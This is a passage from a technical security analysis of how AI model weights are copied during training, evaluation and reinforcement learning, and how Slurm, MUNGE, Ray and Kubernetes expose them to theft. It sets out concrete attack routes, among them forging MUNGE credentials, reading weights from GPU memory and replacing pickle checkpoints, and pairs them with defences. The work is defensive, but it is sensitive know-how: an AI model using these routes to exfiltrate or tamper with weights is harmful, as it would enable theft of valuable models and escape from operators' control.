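Code size is therefore a rough measure of risk, but few figures exist. The Linux kernel had close to 40 million lines of source code in April 2026, according to a news report cited in *The Linux Kernel Tree About To Hit 40 Million Lines* (Teo, 2026). AMD's graphics driver accounted for more than six million of them. A storage server loads only a fraction of this code, so the total overstates what an attacker can reach. Lustre adds code beyond this total because the kernel's developers removed it in 2018, partly for lack of progress (Edge, 2025).

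No dated line count seems to be available for Lustre, 3FS or Tectonic. Lustre and 3FS are open source, so an operator could count the lines its own servers run, but Tectonic's code is internal to Meta. Lustre's rate of change gives some idea of its scale. By Jones's figures, version 2.17 contained about 1,400 changes, more than half of them written by the storage company DDN. Each change could fix or introduce a flaw, and an operator who relies on Lustre to protect readable weights has to trust them all.

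## Copies made for evaluation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers load stored checkpoints to restart failed runs, test the model, fine-tune it and prepare it for release. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to reshard a checkpoint in a six-month period. Resharding means rearranging the shards to fit a different number or layout of GPUs.

| Reason for resharding | Count | Share | Average length of a separate resharding job |
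|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming pretraining | 1,870 | 5% | 31 minutes |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 | 38% | 11 minutes |
| Evaluation | 19,844 | 57% | 10 minutes |

The count leaves out restarts on an unchanged layout, which need no resharding, so recovery must account for more than 5 percent of all loads. It also covers only one company and mixes text, image and video models. Most of the jobs were small. Jobs using Megatron averaged 301 GPUs, and those using the next two most common frameworks averaged 25 and 6.

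A single very large run fails more often, and the run in the worked example would restart about 420 times in 54 days. But if its operator evaluated one in ten of its 5,700 checkpoints, evaluation jobs would load 570, more than the restarts would. With recovery copies in host memory, as in GEMINI, almost no restart would read from remote storage, and evaluation and later training stages would be nearly the only reasons to read from it.

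### Resharding in a separate job or at load time

ByteDance's engineers used to reshard checkpoints offline. They submitted a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged its shards with a script and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The training or evaluation job had to wait for it to finish. Each script had to match the model's design and the old and new layouts, and the longest ran to 3,193 lines of Python. The output fitted only one layout, so engineers could not freely reuse it.

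Each of these jobs is another program that can read and write a complete set of weights, and it leaves another set in storage. If the operator of the worked run evaluated the model once an hour and resharded the 32-bit weights offline each time, storage would hold 1,296 extra sets, or 3.5 PB, after 54 days unless someone deleted them.

Resharding at load time avoids the extra stored copy. In ByteCheckpoint, each process compares the positions in the metadata file with the part of the model it now needs. If eight processes saved a 24-row matrix, three rows each, and six processes now load it, the second process needs rows 5 to 8. It reads the last two rows of the second shard and the first two of the third.

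ByteCheckpoint can reshard a checkpoint while loading it. It took 54 seconds to load a 70-billion-parameter model saved on 4,800 GPUs onto 2,400, or 116 seconds when it also loaded the position in the training data. Megatron's own tool, which can also reshard at load time, took 65 seconds without the data position. Either tool would remove the need for a separate resharding job, which requires write permission and leaves another copy of the weights in storage. The machines that load the checkpoint still receive readable weights, and ByteCheckpoint first places the files in their shared memory.

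### Evaluation and fine-tuning jobs

An evaluation job needs only the 16-bit weights, which make up a sixth of the saved state. It usually runs on separate machines, so a complete copy of the weights leaves the training hosts. Wan and colleagues report that evaluation jobs typically download new checkpoints soon after the training job saves them, and that later access is rare unless something went wrong in training.

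ByteDance keeps all checkpoint files so that engineers can trace problems back, though one checkpoint a day would usually be enough for this. It moves older files from flash to hard disks but preserves their original paths, so a stolen credential that covers those paths would also give access to months of old weights.

The operator could also run some tests on the training GPUs. Measuring the model's error on unseen text works in the training layout and needs no extra copy. Tests in which the model writes long answers are slower there, and the whole cluster has to wait for them. If the worked run paused for two minutes every three hours, it would lose 1.1 percent of its time, or the work of about 180 GPUs. A separate evaluation pool could be much smaller than that, so most operators will prefer to make the extra copy.

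Fine-tuning also spreads the weights to more jobs. ByteDance's six-month record lists 13,727 pretraining jobs and 68,621 post-training jobs that used Megatron. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A job that fine-tunes a finished model loads a complete set of weights and normally saves its own checkpoints of a version that follows instructions better. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The job can then save only the additions, which are of little use to a thief without the original model.

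### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and a program or another model scores the answers. The model runs on inference engines, each of which is a group of GPUs that together hold a complete set of weights. A trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and sends the new weights to the inference engines, and the loop starts again.

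Writing the answers takes most of the time. From measurements on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, *NeMo-DCR* (2026) derives times of about 3.4 hours for writing, 23 minutes for training and 7 minutes for sending the weights in one pass through the loop. Operators therefore run many engines at once. In *WeightBridge* (2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues ran Kimi K2 with a trainer on 32 hosts and eight engines on four hosts each. The table applies that arrangement to a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters.

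| Copy | Complete sets | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's working weights | 1 | 1.3 TB |
| Inference engines | 8 | 10.7 TB |
| Reference model, if the method uses one | 1 | 1.3 TB |
| Reward model, if the tasks need one | 1, of a different model | Up to 1.3 TB, assumed |
| Copies in host memory during an update | 0 to 33 | 0 to 44 TB |

The trainer also holds the 32-bit master copy and the optimizer state. A reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which some methods use to keep the new version from drifting too far. A reward model scores answers that a program can't check, such as chat replies. Developers often build it from an earlier version of the same model, so it deserves similar protection.

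Jiang and colleagues describe an internal framework at Meta that would produce the 33 copies in host memory. Its trainer first copies the weights to host memory, and every inference host then assembles the full model in its own memory.

A thief needs to read far fewer hosts in this phase. In the worked run, a complete set of weights is spread over 64 hosts during pretraining, while one of these engines holds it on four. Moonshot AI ran DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor of the same size, at 8 bits per weight on 16 GPUs, or two hosts. The engines' hosts can also be more exposed, because training on software or web tasks connects the engines to outside services and to sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running the model's code.

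Training could run with a single engine, but at Kimi K2's proportions each pass would take about seven times as long, so the other seven sets of weights are hard to do without.

### How new weights reach the engines

The trainer and the engines split the model differently, so every update involves resharding. Earlier systems passed the weights through a shared filesystem or a database. *Laminar* (2025) reports that serializing a 4 GB shard took about eight seconds, making this method impractical for large models. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) puts the time to update Kimi K2 through disk at several minutes. At 2.8 to 3.9 hours per pass, a month of reinforcement learning would write about 190 to 260 complete versions to storage.

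Moonshot AI avoids storage with a program called checkpoint-engine. In its setup, the trainer and the engines take turns on the same GPUs and run in two containers, which are isolated software environments, on each host. An update has four steps:

1. The shards go from the trainer into the hosts' ordinary memory.
2. The hosts copy their shards back to GPU memory, a piece at a time.
3. The GPUs broadcast each piece to all the others, which receive it in a buffer shared with the inference software.
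4. Each engine process copies the part it needs from the buffer.

An update of Kimi K2 originally took up to 10 minutes, according to Moonshot AI's *How Kimi K2 Achieves Efficient RL Parameter Updates*. Grouping small arrays into large pieces and overlapping steps 3 and 4 cut this to two minutes. Letting all hosts perform step 2 at once, along with smaller changes to the inference software, cut it to about 20 seconds. The package page, *Checkpoint Engine*, lists 11.3 seconds for DeepSeek-V3.1 with 16 engines on 256 GPUs. Moonshot AI made these measurements itself, but the software is open source, so others can repeat them. The 20-second and 11.3-second updates are much shorter than the seven minutes in *NeMo-DCR*, which may include other work around the transfer.

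This design needs no second pool of machines, which limits the number of hosts with access to the weights. But each GPU receives the entire model during every update and keeps only part of it. Moonshot AI accepted the redundant traffic to keep the training and inference software separate. A thief who controlled one host could record all the weights in 20 seconds. After the update, a restarted engine can fetch its weights from the copies in other hosts' memory within 40 seconds.

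WeightBridge sends each host only the weights it needs. To learn which those are, it loads a fake checkpoint in which every number is its own position in the file, then checks where the positions end up. Jiang and colleagues give a lower bound for the transfer time:

T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v)

M is the size of the model, B_T the trainer's total outgoing bandwidth, M_v the data that inference host v needs and B_v that host's incoming bandwidth. The slowest host sets the minimum transfer time. In the Kimi K2 test, each host could move 400 GB per second, so the trainer's 32 hosts could send the 2.05 TB in 0.16 seconds. Each inference host needed at least a quarter of the model, and receiving it takes about 1.3 seconds. The measured transfer took roughly 3 seconds, 2.12 times the minimum.

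Jiang and colleagues report that WeightBridge cuts GPU waiting time by a factor of up to 42 compared with Miles, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning. That figure is for their smallest model, which has 16 billion parameters. For Kimi K2, the factor was 5.4 against the better of Miles's two methods. WeightBridge requires the same number format on both sides and a fixed set of machines.

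Fewer copies also made the updates faster. For a model with 30 billion parameters, GPUs waited 0.14 seconds when the weights went directly from GPU to GPU and 0.61 seconds when they were copied through host memory on both sides. The test used a very fast network, and Jiang and colleagues expect copying through host memory to help when the trainer and inference engines are in separate clusters. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the direct route outside a test, sending weights from the trainer's GPUs to two or three times as many inference GPUs without passing through host memory or object storage.

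Other systems trade copies for speed or flexibility:

- LMSYS cut an update of Kimi K2 from 53 to 7.2 seconds by giving each of 256 training processes a 32 GB buffer in host memory, enough in total for eight sets at 8 bits per weight. For two of the eight models tested, this method was slower than the old one.
- In *RLBoost* (2025), every training host keeps the full model in its ordinary memory so that engines on spare GPUs can fetch it at any time. A thief would need to read only one of these hosts, and the spare GPUs may be machines that a cloud provider can reclaim at short notice.
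- *fabric-lib* (2025) describes training GPUs writing straight into the memory of inference GPUs through RDMA, a way for network cards to access another machine's memory without involving its processor. The receiving software is unaware of the transfer, so an attacker with the same access could change the weights without alerting it.

An operator may also run the inference engines in a different cluster. *NeMo-DCR* describes sending only the changes to the weights, in compressed form. For a trillion-parameter model, this reduces the time for an update between clusters from 87.5 minutes to between 2.5 and 5 minutes. Someone who intercepted the changes would need a complete earlier version to reconstruct the weights, but the second cluster holds complete copies and adds another group of administrators.

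### Ray

Many teams coordinate the trainer, the engines and the scoring programs with Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. Ray often runs inside a job that Slurm or Kubernetes has started, where it acts as a second scheduler. One machine, the head node, tracks all hosts and processes, and an agent on each host starts processes on request. A developer's program can call a function on another host almost as if it were local. Ray serializes the function with a form of pickle and runs it there.

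Anyone who can submit a job to the head node can therefore run code on every host in the Ray cluster, including those with weights in memory. Ray is designed for a trusted network, and many installations accept jobs without a password. The flaws in Ray that RAND lists matter most in these installations. Security researchers have reported attacks on Ray clusters left open to the internet, in which the intruders mainly mined cryptocurrency. Closing the cluster to the internet keeps these intruders out, but an attacker who already controls a machine on the internal network could still submit a job.

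Ray has direct access to the weights if they pass through its object store, which is shared memory that processes use to exchange data. When the store fills up, Ray can move its contents to local disk, where deleted data may linger. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for vLLM, a widely used inference program. Ray Direct Transport moves shards between GPUs without using the object store, so Ray has only indirect access to the weights.

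Ray is not essential. Moonshot AI does not use it and deploys its trainer and engines much as it deploys its public service. An operator who did the same would still have to secure the connection that controls the engines. The sample command on the package page starts vLLM in a development mode that accepts connections on every network address, which would be dangerous outside a test.

### Averages, low-precision versions and exports

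Some developers average the weights from several checkpoints to get a better final model, as Meta did for Llama 3. This seems to require keeping all of those checkpoints, but a program can update the average each time a new one arrives:

a_k = a_(k−1) + (w_k − a_(k−1)) / k

Here w_k is the set of weights in the k-th checkpoint and a_k is the average of the first k. For k = 2, the formula gives w_1 + (w_2 − w_1)/2, the ordinary average of the two. To average ten checkpoints of the worked run, the operator would keep one extra set of 2.7 TB instead of ten sets totalling 27 TB. The operator must decide in advance when the averaging starts.

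Developers also make low-precision versions, which run on fewer machines. Applied Compute, an AI company, reports that an engine with 4-bit weights ran well on two hosts and could fit on one, while the 16-bit version needed four. At 336 GB, the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a single host with eight 80 GB GPUs. Making such a version can require another temporary copy because, according to Jiang and colleagues, the trainer has to gather each split array in full before rounding it.

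An export is the copy of a model that leaves the training cluster for use. It typically contains only the weights, stored at 16 bits or fewer per weight in a format that common inference programs can read, which makes it the most convenient copy to steal. One project may produce several exports. *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, announces the release of both the base model and the post-trained one. Moonshot AI's inference services used to load weights into shared memory on each host before starting. Many now start through checkpoint-engine, which can also keep several models registered at once so that testers can switch between them.

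### Which copies the project needs

In the table, a copy is needed for training if the run can't continue without it, and needed for the project if the company can't test, develop or release the model without it. A copy made for convenience saves only time or engineering work.

| Copy | Status | How an operator could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint resharded offline | Convenience | Reshard at load time |
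| Weights on evaluation hosts | Needed for the project | Run simple tests on the training GPUs |
| Starting weights for fine-tuning | Needed for the project | Let all jobs read one stored copy |
| Trainer and first inference engine | Needed for training | Use the same GPUs for both |
| Further inference engines | Convenience, but training slows sharply without them | Use the trainer's GPUs |
| Reference and reward models | Needed for training, if the method uses them | Choose tasks that a program can score |
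| Copies in host memory during updates | Convenience | Send weights from GPU to GPU |
| Averaged weights | Convenience | Keep one running average |
| Low-precision version for training | Convenience | Run the engines at 16 bits |
| Export for deployment | Needed for the project | Export only the versions to be released |

The operator can also have a single export job write 16-bit weights to a second folder, perhaps once a day, and let evaluation and fine-tuning jobs read only from there. This adds one stored set of weights for each version kept, but only the training account and the export job would then need to read the full checkpoints.

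## Slurm and its control over training machines

Limiting full checkpoints to the training account protects them only if nobody else can act as that account. On many large clusters, Slurm decides which account a program runs under. According to NVIDIA, more than half of the 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, and so do developers of large AI models. Slurm is maintained by SchedMD, a company its developers founded. NVIDIA bought SchedMD in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). An operator may therefore depend on one company for its GPUs, their drivers and the scheduler.

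### The parts of Slurm

Slurm consists of several programs on different machines. One of them must run as root, the Linux account with full administrator rights.

| Program | Where it runs | What it does | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (slurmctld) | One machine, often with a backup | Queues jobs, chooses hosts, records their state | Ordinary service account |
| Agent (slurmd) | Every training host | Starts and kills the processes of jobs | Root |
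| Step process (slurmstepd) | Every training host, once per job step | Prepares and supervises the job's processes | Starts as root |
| Accounting service (slurmdbd) | A separate machine, optional | Records jobs, users and their limits | Ordinary service account |
| User commands | Login hosts | Submit, list and cancel jobs | The user's own |

SchedMD's *Overview* compares Slurm's agent, slurmd, to a remote shell, which runs commands sent from another machine. Slurm's programs don't need to read the weights, so their access is indirect. But an attacker who takes over the agent on a training host gains root access there and can read GPU memory.

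### From submission to running processes

Suppose the training account in the worked run has the user ID 5000. Linux identifies users by such numbers, and SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* requires every machine in the cluster to use the same number for the same user. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how a job starts:

1. An engineer submits the job on a login host. The command sends the controller the job's requirements, together with a credential that contains the user ID and group ID.
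2. The controller runs the request through any plugins the site has installed, which may change it. It checks that the user may make the request and queues the job until 2,048 hosts are free.
3. The job's script starts on the first host and asks the controller for a job step, a set of processes that run together. The controller returns a digitally signed credential listing the hosts and other resources that the step may use.
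4. The script's launch command sends this credential and the program's name to the agent on the first host. That agent checks the signature and forwards the request to the others. If every agent forwarded it to 50 more, two rounds would reach all 2,048 hosts.
5. Each agent checks that nobody has cancelled the job, then starts a step process. The step process sets up communication between hosts, switches to user ID 5000 and starts the training processes.

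The controller is not directly involved in the launch, which keeps its workload low. The hosts rely on the signed credential instead, so anyone who could forge one might be able to start programs on them without the controller.

Each host receives the user's identity only as a numeric user ID. Hosts don't require the user's password, and the shared filesystem normally accepts the ID that the host reports. SchedMD explains in *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* that a job inside Slurm runs with all the trust placed in that user.

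According to SchedMD, the agent must run as root because it starts and manages users' jobs. It can also run a cleanup script when a job ends. Slurm's configuration file names this script and the plugin folder, and every host must have the same version of the file. An attacker who can change the file everywhere could therefore choose code that runs as root on all 2,048 hosts. Some sites let the hosts fetch the file from the controller, which gives the controller this power even though it runs under an ordinary account.

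### MUNGE and its shared key

The controller needs to know whether a request that claims to come from user 5000 really does. By default, Slurm relies on MUNGE, a small authentication service with a background program on every machine. All copies of the program hold the same secret key:

1. The engineer's command asks the MUNGE program on its own machine for a credential. The program gets the user's ID from the operating system.
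2. It writes the user ID, the group ID and the time into a short message, then adds a code computed from the message and the key.
3. The MUNGE program on the receiving machine recomputes the code with its copy of the key. If the codes match and the message is recent, Slurm accepts the user ID.

Using the same key to check and create credentials is a weakness, because any machine that can verify user 5000 can also create a credential for user 5000 or root. In the worked run, 2,051 machines would hold the key, including one controller, one accounting machine and one login host. File permissions protect each copy, but root can bypass them. SchedMD warns that users with root access on a machine that submits jobs could read the keys and run jobs as root on the cluster.

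### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw that let attackers obtain the key without root access. According to Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*, someone with local access to a machine could obtain key material from the MUNGE program and use it to impersonate any user. This includes root, according to *CVE-2026-25506 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixed it.

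A security audit found the flaw, which Dunlap rated 7.7 out of 10 for severity. He knew of no attacks that used it, but some could have gone unnoticed because a forged credential looks the same as a genuine one.

In the worked run, an attacker might start with a monitoring tool's account on one training host. The account has no permission to read any checkpoint. With the key material, the attacker could submit a job as user 5000 and read the checkpoints through it. Lustre's shared keys would not prevent this, because they identify the machine, and the job would be running on an authorized one.

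The attacker could also reach the training hosts during the run. Slurm lets a user add steps to a running job if their user and group IDs match the job's. A forged credential meets that condition. The added step could read the files that the training program leaves in shared memory, because the same account owns them.

MUNGE, which Slurm uses for authentication, never handles weights, and SchedMD's instructions assign its key to a separate account created for the service. But anyone with the key can claim any user ID, and file permissions depend on user IDs. An attacker who has the key can therefore bypass file permissions even if they are all set correctly and the filesystem has no flaw.

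In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), who leads Slurm's development at NVIDIA, advised Slurm sites to treat the MUNGE flaw as a local-root exploit, which gives any user of a machine full control of it. He urged them to install the fix and restart MUNGE on every machine. Several administrators replied that they had done so without disturbing running jobs.

Wickberg did not recommend replacing the MUNGE key at sites that installed the fix promptly, because Slurm has no safe way to change the key while the cluster is running. Dunlap, however, told sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys after the update. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, also advised new keys as a precaution and noted that changing them requires stopping MUNGE on the whole cluster.

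Dunlap and OSG give the better advice against a state attacker, because the update closes the flaw but a stolen key keeps working until the operator replaces it. A state that knew of the flaw earlier could have taken the key long before February. The example run restarts about 420 times in 54 days, so the operator could replace the key during a restart. Even if that took an extra hour, the run would lose less than 0.1 percent of its time.

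### Slurm's own authentication

The February flaw did not affect the MUNGE replacement that Slurm has included since version 23.11. Wickberg still advised against switching to it as an emergency measure, because a site cannot safely change the authentication method while jobs are running.

SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes the replacement for MUNGE. The controller, the agents and the accounting service check credentials themselves, and login hosts run a small additional program to do this, so MUNGE is no longer part of the trusted computing base. Since version 24.05, operators can also list several keys in one file, each with its own expiry date, and change keys without restarting the whole cluster at once. This removes Wickberg's main objection to replacing keys.

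The replacement makes the key easier to change, but every machine still needs a copy. Because that copy can both check and create credentials, an attacker with root access on one host can still impersonate anyone. The key also moves from a small separate program into much larger ones, including the agent.

Slurm's own authentication can also remove the training hosts' dependence on the company's user directory. SchedMD's documentation for running Slurm on Kubernetes describes a setup in which the step process supplies user information to the training hosts, so only the login hosts need a connection to the directory. Without this setup, anyone who controlled the directory could change which user ID an account has on every host.

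Slurm also accepts tokens signed by an outside login system. The controller can check these with a public key, which cannot create new tokens, so this method avoids the weakness of a shared key. But the tokens only cover requests from users to Slurm. Once Slurm has accepted the job, its programs authenticate to each other with MUNGE or the shared Slurm key.

### Other recent flaws

On 2 September 2026, SchedMD's *slurm-announce* (2026) published fixes for eight numbered flaws. The table groups them with some older ones.

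| Type | Flaws | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | CVE-2026-65108, 65138, 65168 | The agent or step process crashes, or an attacker may take it over |
| File handling | CVE-2026-65107, 65109, CVE-2023-41914 | Users change, delete or read files they have no right to |
| Accounting database | CVE-2026-65139, 65140, CVE-2025-43904 | Users alter queries or gain more rights within Slurm |
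| Message checks | CVE-2023-49933 | Altered messages pass as genuine |
| Job layout | CVE-2026-65165 | Slurm accepts a job step whose list of hosts contradicts its host count |

The memory errors are the most dangerous for secrecy. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes one that attackers can control before the step process switches from root to the user's account. If an attacker could build a working exploit from it, they could read the weights in that host's GPU memory.

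The file-handling flaws are better suited to tampering. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could make Slurm's file-distribution feature write to a path that was normally off limits. An attacker who used this to replace a pickle-format checkpoint could run their own code when training next restarted. Debian's *CVE-2026-65109* describes a container-cleanup flaw that could let an attacker delete other people's files on a host, which could stop a training run.

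Two of the accounting flaws involve people who already have some authority over other users. One let operators alter the accounts of administrators. The other let coordinators, who manage a group's account, promote a user to administrator (Wickberg, 2025, *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11 are now available (CVE-2025-43904)*). A cluster with one user doesn't need any of these roles.

Fixes can take a long time to reach the machines that need them. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026), published in May, covers Slurm flaws numbered in 2023. Debian's pages on the September flaws list fixed packages for newer releases but mark the Debian 12 package as vulnerable. SchedMD told its paying customers about the September flaws two weeks before it told the public, and gave them patches on request. This lets large sites update early, but a state that obtained a patch could study it to find the flaw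 before most sites had the fix.

Slurm version 25.11.2 has 551,323 lines of C, according to *Authentication Plugins*, a page from the Slurm source code that Debian distributes. That is about one seventieth the size of the Linux kernel, but Slurm's agent on every training host accepts requests over the network and acts on them as root. No host runs all of this code, since the total includes the controller, the accounting service and many optional plugins. SchedMD says the code that allocates, starts and ends jobs is tens of thousands of lines long, so it may be only about a tenth of the total.

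### Login hosts and shared storage

The usual layout around Slurm comes from research centres, where many projects share one machine. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into four zones: login hosts, compute hosts, storage and management machines. The scheduler is in the management zone.

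Only the login hosts connect directly to outside networks, so outside attacks reach them first. Many users share these hosts and can often see each other's commands and jobs. Login hosts usually also give access to the shared filesystem, so someone with a stolen login to the training account could read checkpoints without submitting a Slurm job.

Guo and colleagues treat schedulers as privileged programs because schedulers act on behalf of users. They observe that file permissions and the operating system are often the only barriers between users. Depending on the configuration, root access on one compute host may give root access to every machine in the system. Similarly, a hostile machine that connects to the filesystem can control everything on it.

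The guide recommends several defences that suit the worked run:

- Physically separate networks for management and for training traffic, so a training process can't easily reach the machines that control it.
- Multi-factor login, which makes a stolen password insufficient.
- Rebooting hosts and resetting GPUs between jobs, which would clear the weights that a training run leaves in shared memory and the page cache.
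- Encryption with separate keys for each user or group, so that even a system administrator cannot read the files.

Slurm does not provide all of these controls by itself. For example, it does not stop users from logging into training hosts where they have no job unless the site adds a module that blocks them.

Guo and colleagues call their guide conceptual rather than a list of requirements, and they do not grade its measures by how strong an attacker each could stop. Many research centres resist security measures that slow their work, so the guide balances security against speed in a way that a company protecting its most valuable model might reject. NIST followed it with a draft, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which lists large-scale AI training among the uses of high-performance computing.

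### What a single run needs from Slurm

A cluster that trains one model for 54 days has one user and one large job. The table separates what Slurm must do for that job from what it does when people share a cluster.

| Function | Needed for one fixed run? |
|---|---|
| Start the training processes on a known set of hosts | Yes |
| Give every process its position and a way to contact the others | Yes |
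| Stop the job after a failure, swap in a healthy host and restart | Yes |
| Record which program ran on which hosts | Yes, to investigate failures and attacks |
| Queue jobs and set priorities between them | No, only for sharing |
| Track users, their limits and their administrators | No, only for sharing |
| Switch between user IDs | No, only for sharing |
| Accept new jobs from login hosts at any time | No, though it is convenient |
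| Offer a web interface or distribute files to hosts | No, though it is convenient |

The four necessary functions still have to work reliably, since the run restarts about every three hours. Slurm's controller keeps a record of its jobs on disk, and if it starts without that record, it cancels all queued and running jobs. An attacker who only wanted to stop the run could delete the record and wait for the controller to restart.

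A much simpler launcher could do the necessary work, especially if it accepted only signed jobs for a fixed set of hosts. It might not need root to start the training processes, because it would never switch between users. Replacing hosts and resetting GPUs would still require administrator rights, but a separate tool that accepts no jobs could do both.

Most companies also need to evaluate and fine-tune the model while it trains, so they can't avoid sharing entirely. They could run these jobs on a second cluster with its own Slurm installation, hosts and key. An attacker who stole that key could read the exported weights, but could not start jobs as the training account on the training cluster. The operator should also keep the accounting databases separate, because Slurm can manage several clusters through one database, which would let a flaw in the second cluster's accounting affect the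 training cluster.

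## Kubernetes and its control over training machines

Kubernetes does much the same job as Slurm, but it gives each host its own credential with limited rights instead of a shared key that lets every host impersonate every user. However, Kubernetes runs more software with administrator rights on each host and has many more permissions that an operator can grant by mistake.

### The parts of Kubernetes

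Kubernetes runs programs in containers. A container has its own files and libraries and a restricted view of the host, but it shares the host's kernel with the other containers on that host. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and each pod runs on a single host. Operators can divide a cluster into namespaces, which group pods and other items so that teams can have different permissions.

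In the worked run, each of the 2,048 hosts would run one training pod with eight GPUs. The Kubernetes documentation lists the core components that manage pods. A GPU cluster also needs plugins for its GPUs and storage.

| Component | Where it runs | What it does | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Control-plane machines | Receives requests, checks them and records the results | Indirect |
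| etcd | Control-plane machines | Database that holds the state of the cluster, including passwords and tokens | Indirect |
| Scheduler | Control-plane machines | Chooses a host for each pod | Indirect |
| Controller manager | Control-plane machines | Creates the pods that a job needs and replaces lost ones | Indirect |
| Kubelet | Every host | Agent that starts, checks and stops pods | Indirect |
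| Container runtime | Every host | Creates the containers | Indirect |
| GPU plugin | Every host | Reports the host's GPUs and assigns them to pods | Indirect |
| Storage plugin | Every host | Connects pods to shared storage | Depends on the type |

A Lustre storage plugin only mounts the filesystem, and Lustre's own client then moves the data. Plugins for object stores often run a program that turns file operations into web requests. Readable shards pass through that program, so it has direct access to the weights.

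The Kubernetes scheduler has less power than Slurm's controller, which both chooses the hosts and signs the credentials that let a job start on them. The Kubernetes scheduler only places pods that someone else has created, so an attacker who controlled it could disrupt the run but would need another flaw to start their own program.

Most of the control over the machines lies in the API server and etcd. According to O'Reilly's *Securing the Cluster*, a user with full permissions on the API server has the equivalent of root access to every machine in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*, anyone who can write to etcd has the same access.

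### From a request to a mounted checkpoint folder

Suppose an engineer starts the worked run as a Kubernetes job:

1. The engineer sends the API server a description of the job. It lists 2,048 pods with eight GPUs each, the container image with the training program, a storage volume for checkpoints and a service account. A service account is an identity for programs rather than people.
2. The API server verifies who the engineer is and whether their role allows them to create jobs in this namespace. It then applies the cluster's admission policies, which are rules about what a request may contain, and writes the job to etcd.
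3. The controller manager creates records for the 2,048 pods.
4. The scheduler assigns each pod to a host. A training run needs all its pods at once, so operators often add queueing software that holds the pods back until enough hosts are free.
5. The kubelet on each host sees its new pod in the API server's records, and the GPU plugin assigns the pod eight GPUs.
6. The kubelet passes a token for the pod's service account to the storage plugin. The plugin uses it to log in to the storage system and mounts the checkpoint folder on the host.
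7. The container runtime creates the container and attaches the folder. An extension from NVIDIA, the Container Toolkit, makes the GPUs and their driver files available inside the container. The training program can now load the latest checkpoint as if from a local folder.

The exchange in step 6 follows Kubernetes' *KEP-5538*, a design document for storage plugins. The exchange happens only if the plugin requests tokens and the storage system accepts them. Otherwise, the plugin logs in with a stored password or access key.

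After a failure, Kubernetes can repeat steps 3 to 7 automatically. The example run restarts about 420 times in 54 days, so its storage credentials must be available to the hosts at all hours. An operator can require several people to approve an employee's access to the checkpoints, but could hardly require such approval for every restart.

### Who can read the storage credentials

Kubernetes keeps passwords and access keys in objects called Secrets. The description of a storage type can name the Secret that its plugin should use, as in a Kubernetes (2023) example for enlarging a volume. By default, Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted in etcd. They look scrambled because they are written in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

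| Where the credential is | Who can read or use it |
|---|---|
| Secret in etcd | Anyone who may read Secrets in the namespace, create pods there, or open etcd or an unencrypted backup of it |
| Storage plugin | Administrators of the host |
| Plugin's logs | Anyone with access to the logs, if the plugin records its requests |
| Cloud provider's metadata service | Any pod on the host, by default |
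| Separate secret store | The store's administrators and its plugin on each host |

The second way to read a Secret is to create a pod that uses it and have the program in that pod print its value. The Kubernetes documentation on Secrets warns that this works even for a user whose role doesn't allow reading Secrets.

Operators can have the API server encrypt Secrets before it writes them to etcd. The API server holds the key, according to Datadog Security Labs, so encryption protects Secrets on stolen disks and backups but not in a cluster whose API server an attacker controls. If the operator rents a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud provider secures the etcd machines and becomes part of the trusted computing base.

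Short-lived tokens are safer than stored passwords, but they can leak too. Kubernetes' *A Better Way to Pass Service Account Tokens to CSI Drivers* (2026) describes two storage plugins that logged their tokens. The kubelet had passed the tokens in a field meant for ordinary settings, which the usual log filter does not hide. Since version 1.35, a plugin's developers can choose to receive the tokens in a field for secrets instead. The old behaviour remains the default, so an operator has to check each plugin.

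Keeping passwords in a separate secret store removes them from etcd but adds software to the hosts. The kubelet may forward a pod's token through the Kubernetes plugin for such stores to an extension from the store's vendor, which can then impersonate the pod when contacting the store.

Kubernetes limits the damage from a stolen host credential more than MUNGE does. Under the rules in Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet can read only the Secrets and volumes of pods on its own host. With an additional setting, it can modify only its own host's records and pods. An intruder on one training host therefore can't use that host's credential to start jobs elsewhere, but could do so with a MUNGE key.

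All 2,048 training pods normally use the same service account, so one host's storage token may open every checkpoint. An operator could give each pod its own account if the storage system can limit each account to one folder. When training restarts on the same layout, each host needs only the shards it wrote, which are 3.9 GB of the 8.05 TB checkpoint. With separate accounts, a thief would need tokens from all 2,048 hosts to get a complete checkpoint, and would find it easier to read GPU memory on 64 of them. A restart on a different layout would temporarily require broader access rights.

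Separate accounts would not stop someone who can create pods in the training namespace, because a pod can run under any service account there. The operator therefore also has to control who can create pods.

### Permissions that amount to control of the hosts

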